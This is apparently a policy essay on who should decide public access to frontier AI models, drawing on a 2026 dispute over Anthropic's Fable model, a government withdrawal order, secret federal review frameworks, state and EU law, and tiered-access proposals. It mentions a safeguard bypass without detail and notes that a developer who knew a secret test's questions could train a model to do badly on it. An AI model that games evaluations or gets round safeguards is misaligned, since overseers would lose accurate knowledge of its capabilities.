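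Anthropic's position is harder to judge because the company shifted the burden of proof. In April it withheld Mythos Preview until it had working safeguards, but in June it wanted Fable to stay on sale unless the government could show a serious weakness. Anthropic could defend the change by pointing to thousands of hours of testing in between, some of it by the American and British governments. It had also said at Fable's launch that people would probably find narrow ways around the safeguards, so the discovery of one did not contradict that statement. Its argument would have been weaker if Amazon had found a method that unlocked most of Mythos's abilities.

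Anthropic did not object to government involvement as such. The day before Fable returned, it promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It called for regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of a bypass, with four criteria:

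- how far the method takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The first criterion is essentially marginal risk. If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's method would have scored very low on it. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have argued about test results instead of whether a bypass of any kind was enough to recall a model. Someone other than the developer would still need to do the scoring.

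### The review process since the summary deadline

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

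Keeping the test secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The June order calls for a classified test, but does not say that the framework must be secret too. Developers can't game a rule about how long a review lasts or how to contest its result. If such rules are secret, a large developer that helped write them can plan a launch around them, but a small one that can't read them cannot. Critics had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that newcomers could not meet, and a secret framework can have the same effect even if nobody intends it.

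The administration then moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though the Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies under existing law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

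The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones mostly concern how models behave, and none covers whom a company may refuse or how a refused customer could complain.

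### What state and European law ask for

The legal duties that California and the European Union place on developers mostly concern the risks of releasing a model. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

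Neither law makes a company justify keeping a model from the public. A company that releases Fable has to account for the danger, but one that withholds a model for a year doesn't have to account for what biologists or small firms lost. This is understandable, because people usually have no right to buy a product that a company has chosen not to sell. But it means these laws do little to test a company's stated reason for restricting access.

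Duties under US state AI laws may not last either. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an order that calls for national legislation to override state AI laws that "stifle innovation". The order also calls on federal agencies to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard, which could replace some state requirements.

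### Four ways to decide

The events of 2026 offer a partial test of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Information behind the decision | Who can hold the decider to account | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The fullest knowledge of the model and its safeguards, but little secret intelligence about attackers | Owners and customers, and courts once harm has happened | Favouring partners or hindering rivals in the name of safety |
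| Government approval | Intelligence about threats, with technical detail mostly from developers | Voters, legislators and courts, if they can see the reasons | Punishing a disliked company, or reserving a model for the state |
| Independent evaluators | Their own test results, as far as the developer gives them access | Whoever appoints and pays them | Choosing lenient testers, or withholding the version that matters |
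| Published access rules with outside review | Evidence that the rules require from the developer and the applicant | Refused applicants, through an appeal | Writing vague rules, or rules that only favoured customers can meet |

Companies and officials are likely to make opposite mistakes. Suppose releasing a model would bring the public 50 units of benefit but has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10, so the public should expect to gain 40. A company that receives a tenth of the benefit and bears a twentieth of the harm expects to gain 4.5, so it releases the model. An official who gets credit for a tenth of the benefit but takes the blame for all the harm expects to lose 5, and blocks it. If the chance of harm is 8% instead, the expected harm is 80, and the release would leave the public worse off by 30. The official rightly blocks it, but the company still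 expects to gain 1 and releases it.

The figures in this example are invented, and officials also face pressure to let companies sell their products. The Trump administration lifted its controls in less than three weeks, after security experts and members of Congress complained. But the example suggests why neither companies nor governments should decide alone who gets access.

Evaluators could have helped most in June, when the main dispute was about facts. An outside laboratory could probably settle in days whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration as Fable. Evaluators would find it much harder to say whether 120 organisations are too many, or whether a hospital should wait so that a software maker can go first. Those decisions require weighing one group's interests against another's, and skill at testing models gives nobody special authority to make them.

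CAISI is only partly independent. It does not depend on Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that issued the directive. If its testers had publicly concluded that the directive was a mistake, they would have been contradicting the head of their own department.

### Publishing the rules in advance

Two years before these disputes, Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, proposed that developers publish "Responsible Access Policies". They complained that companies' access decisions were often improvised and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

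Their main tool is a grid. The rows are groups of users: governments and their testing institutes, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public. The columns are ways to use a model, which are a chat window, an API, an API that also lets users retrain the model, and a download of the weights. For each combination, the developer records whether the evidence suggests that access would be safe and useful, suggests that the risks are too great, or is insufficient to tell. The developer also commits in advance to the conditions under which it will grant or withdraw access.

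Such a policy would have helped the biologists who spent the summer waiting for trusted access to Mythos 5. A published rule could have set out what qualifications they needed, how long a decision would take and what would end the restriction on everyone else. It would also have made favouritism easier to detect. If the company accepted 90% of the large firms that met the written criteria but 40% of the small ones, it would need to explain the difference.

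Kembery and Reed leave access decisions with the developer, but they want outsiders to be able to audit and contest them. They concede that a badly applied policy could weaken the demand for legislation without making those decisions more responsible. Letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company would reduce that danger. The reviewer would need to see confidential evidence and be able to overturn a refusal, because otherwise the company could publish fair rules and still refuse anyone it chose.

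### Tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take most of the decision about who gets access away from developers. They propose three tiers of AI systems. Anyone could use or download systems in the first tier, which are deliberately limited and meant for learning. The second tier is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as models become more capable. The third is for systems at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use, for approved purposes and with full records.

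A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it can act, the field it works in, and the purpose its developer offers it for. If these factors point to different tiers, the highest applies, so a company could not move a dangerous model down by calling it educational. Toh and Jain consider letting developers assign the tiers, which would be quick but lack independent checks, or regulators, who have authority but tend to be slow and imprecise. They prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that works from published criteria, with an international standards body to keep the tiers consistent between countries.

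Their proposal addresses one of the worst problems in June, when nobody outside the government knew what standard Fable had failed. But it would probably have kept Fable from the public altogether. Fable is a frontier model that can work for long periods without supervision, so it would most likely belong in the third tier. Safeguards could change the conditions of access within that tier but would not move the model to a lower one. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and nearly all of them would have had to use a weaker model.

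The tiers would also need frequent revision. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so by autumn anyone might be able to download a model as capable as one placed in the third tier in June. A regulator could still restrict the closed model, but the restriction would then mostly affect people who obey it. Developers in other countries could publish such models without permission unless their governments adopted the same tiers.

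A government may still need to act quickly when it learns of a danger that the published rules did not foresee. Parliaments often make emergency powers expire, and the same could work here. An order to withdraw a model might lapse after ten days unless officials gave the developer their evidence in writing and an outside laboratory confirmed that the model gave attackers something they did not already have. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could have taken Fable offline on 12 June, but to keep it offline after 22 June it would have had to show that Fable could do something Haiku could not.
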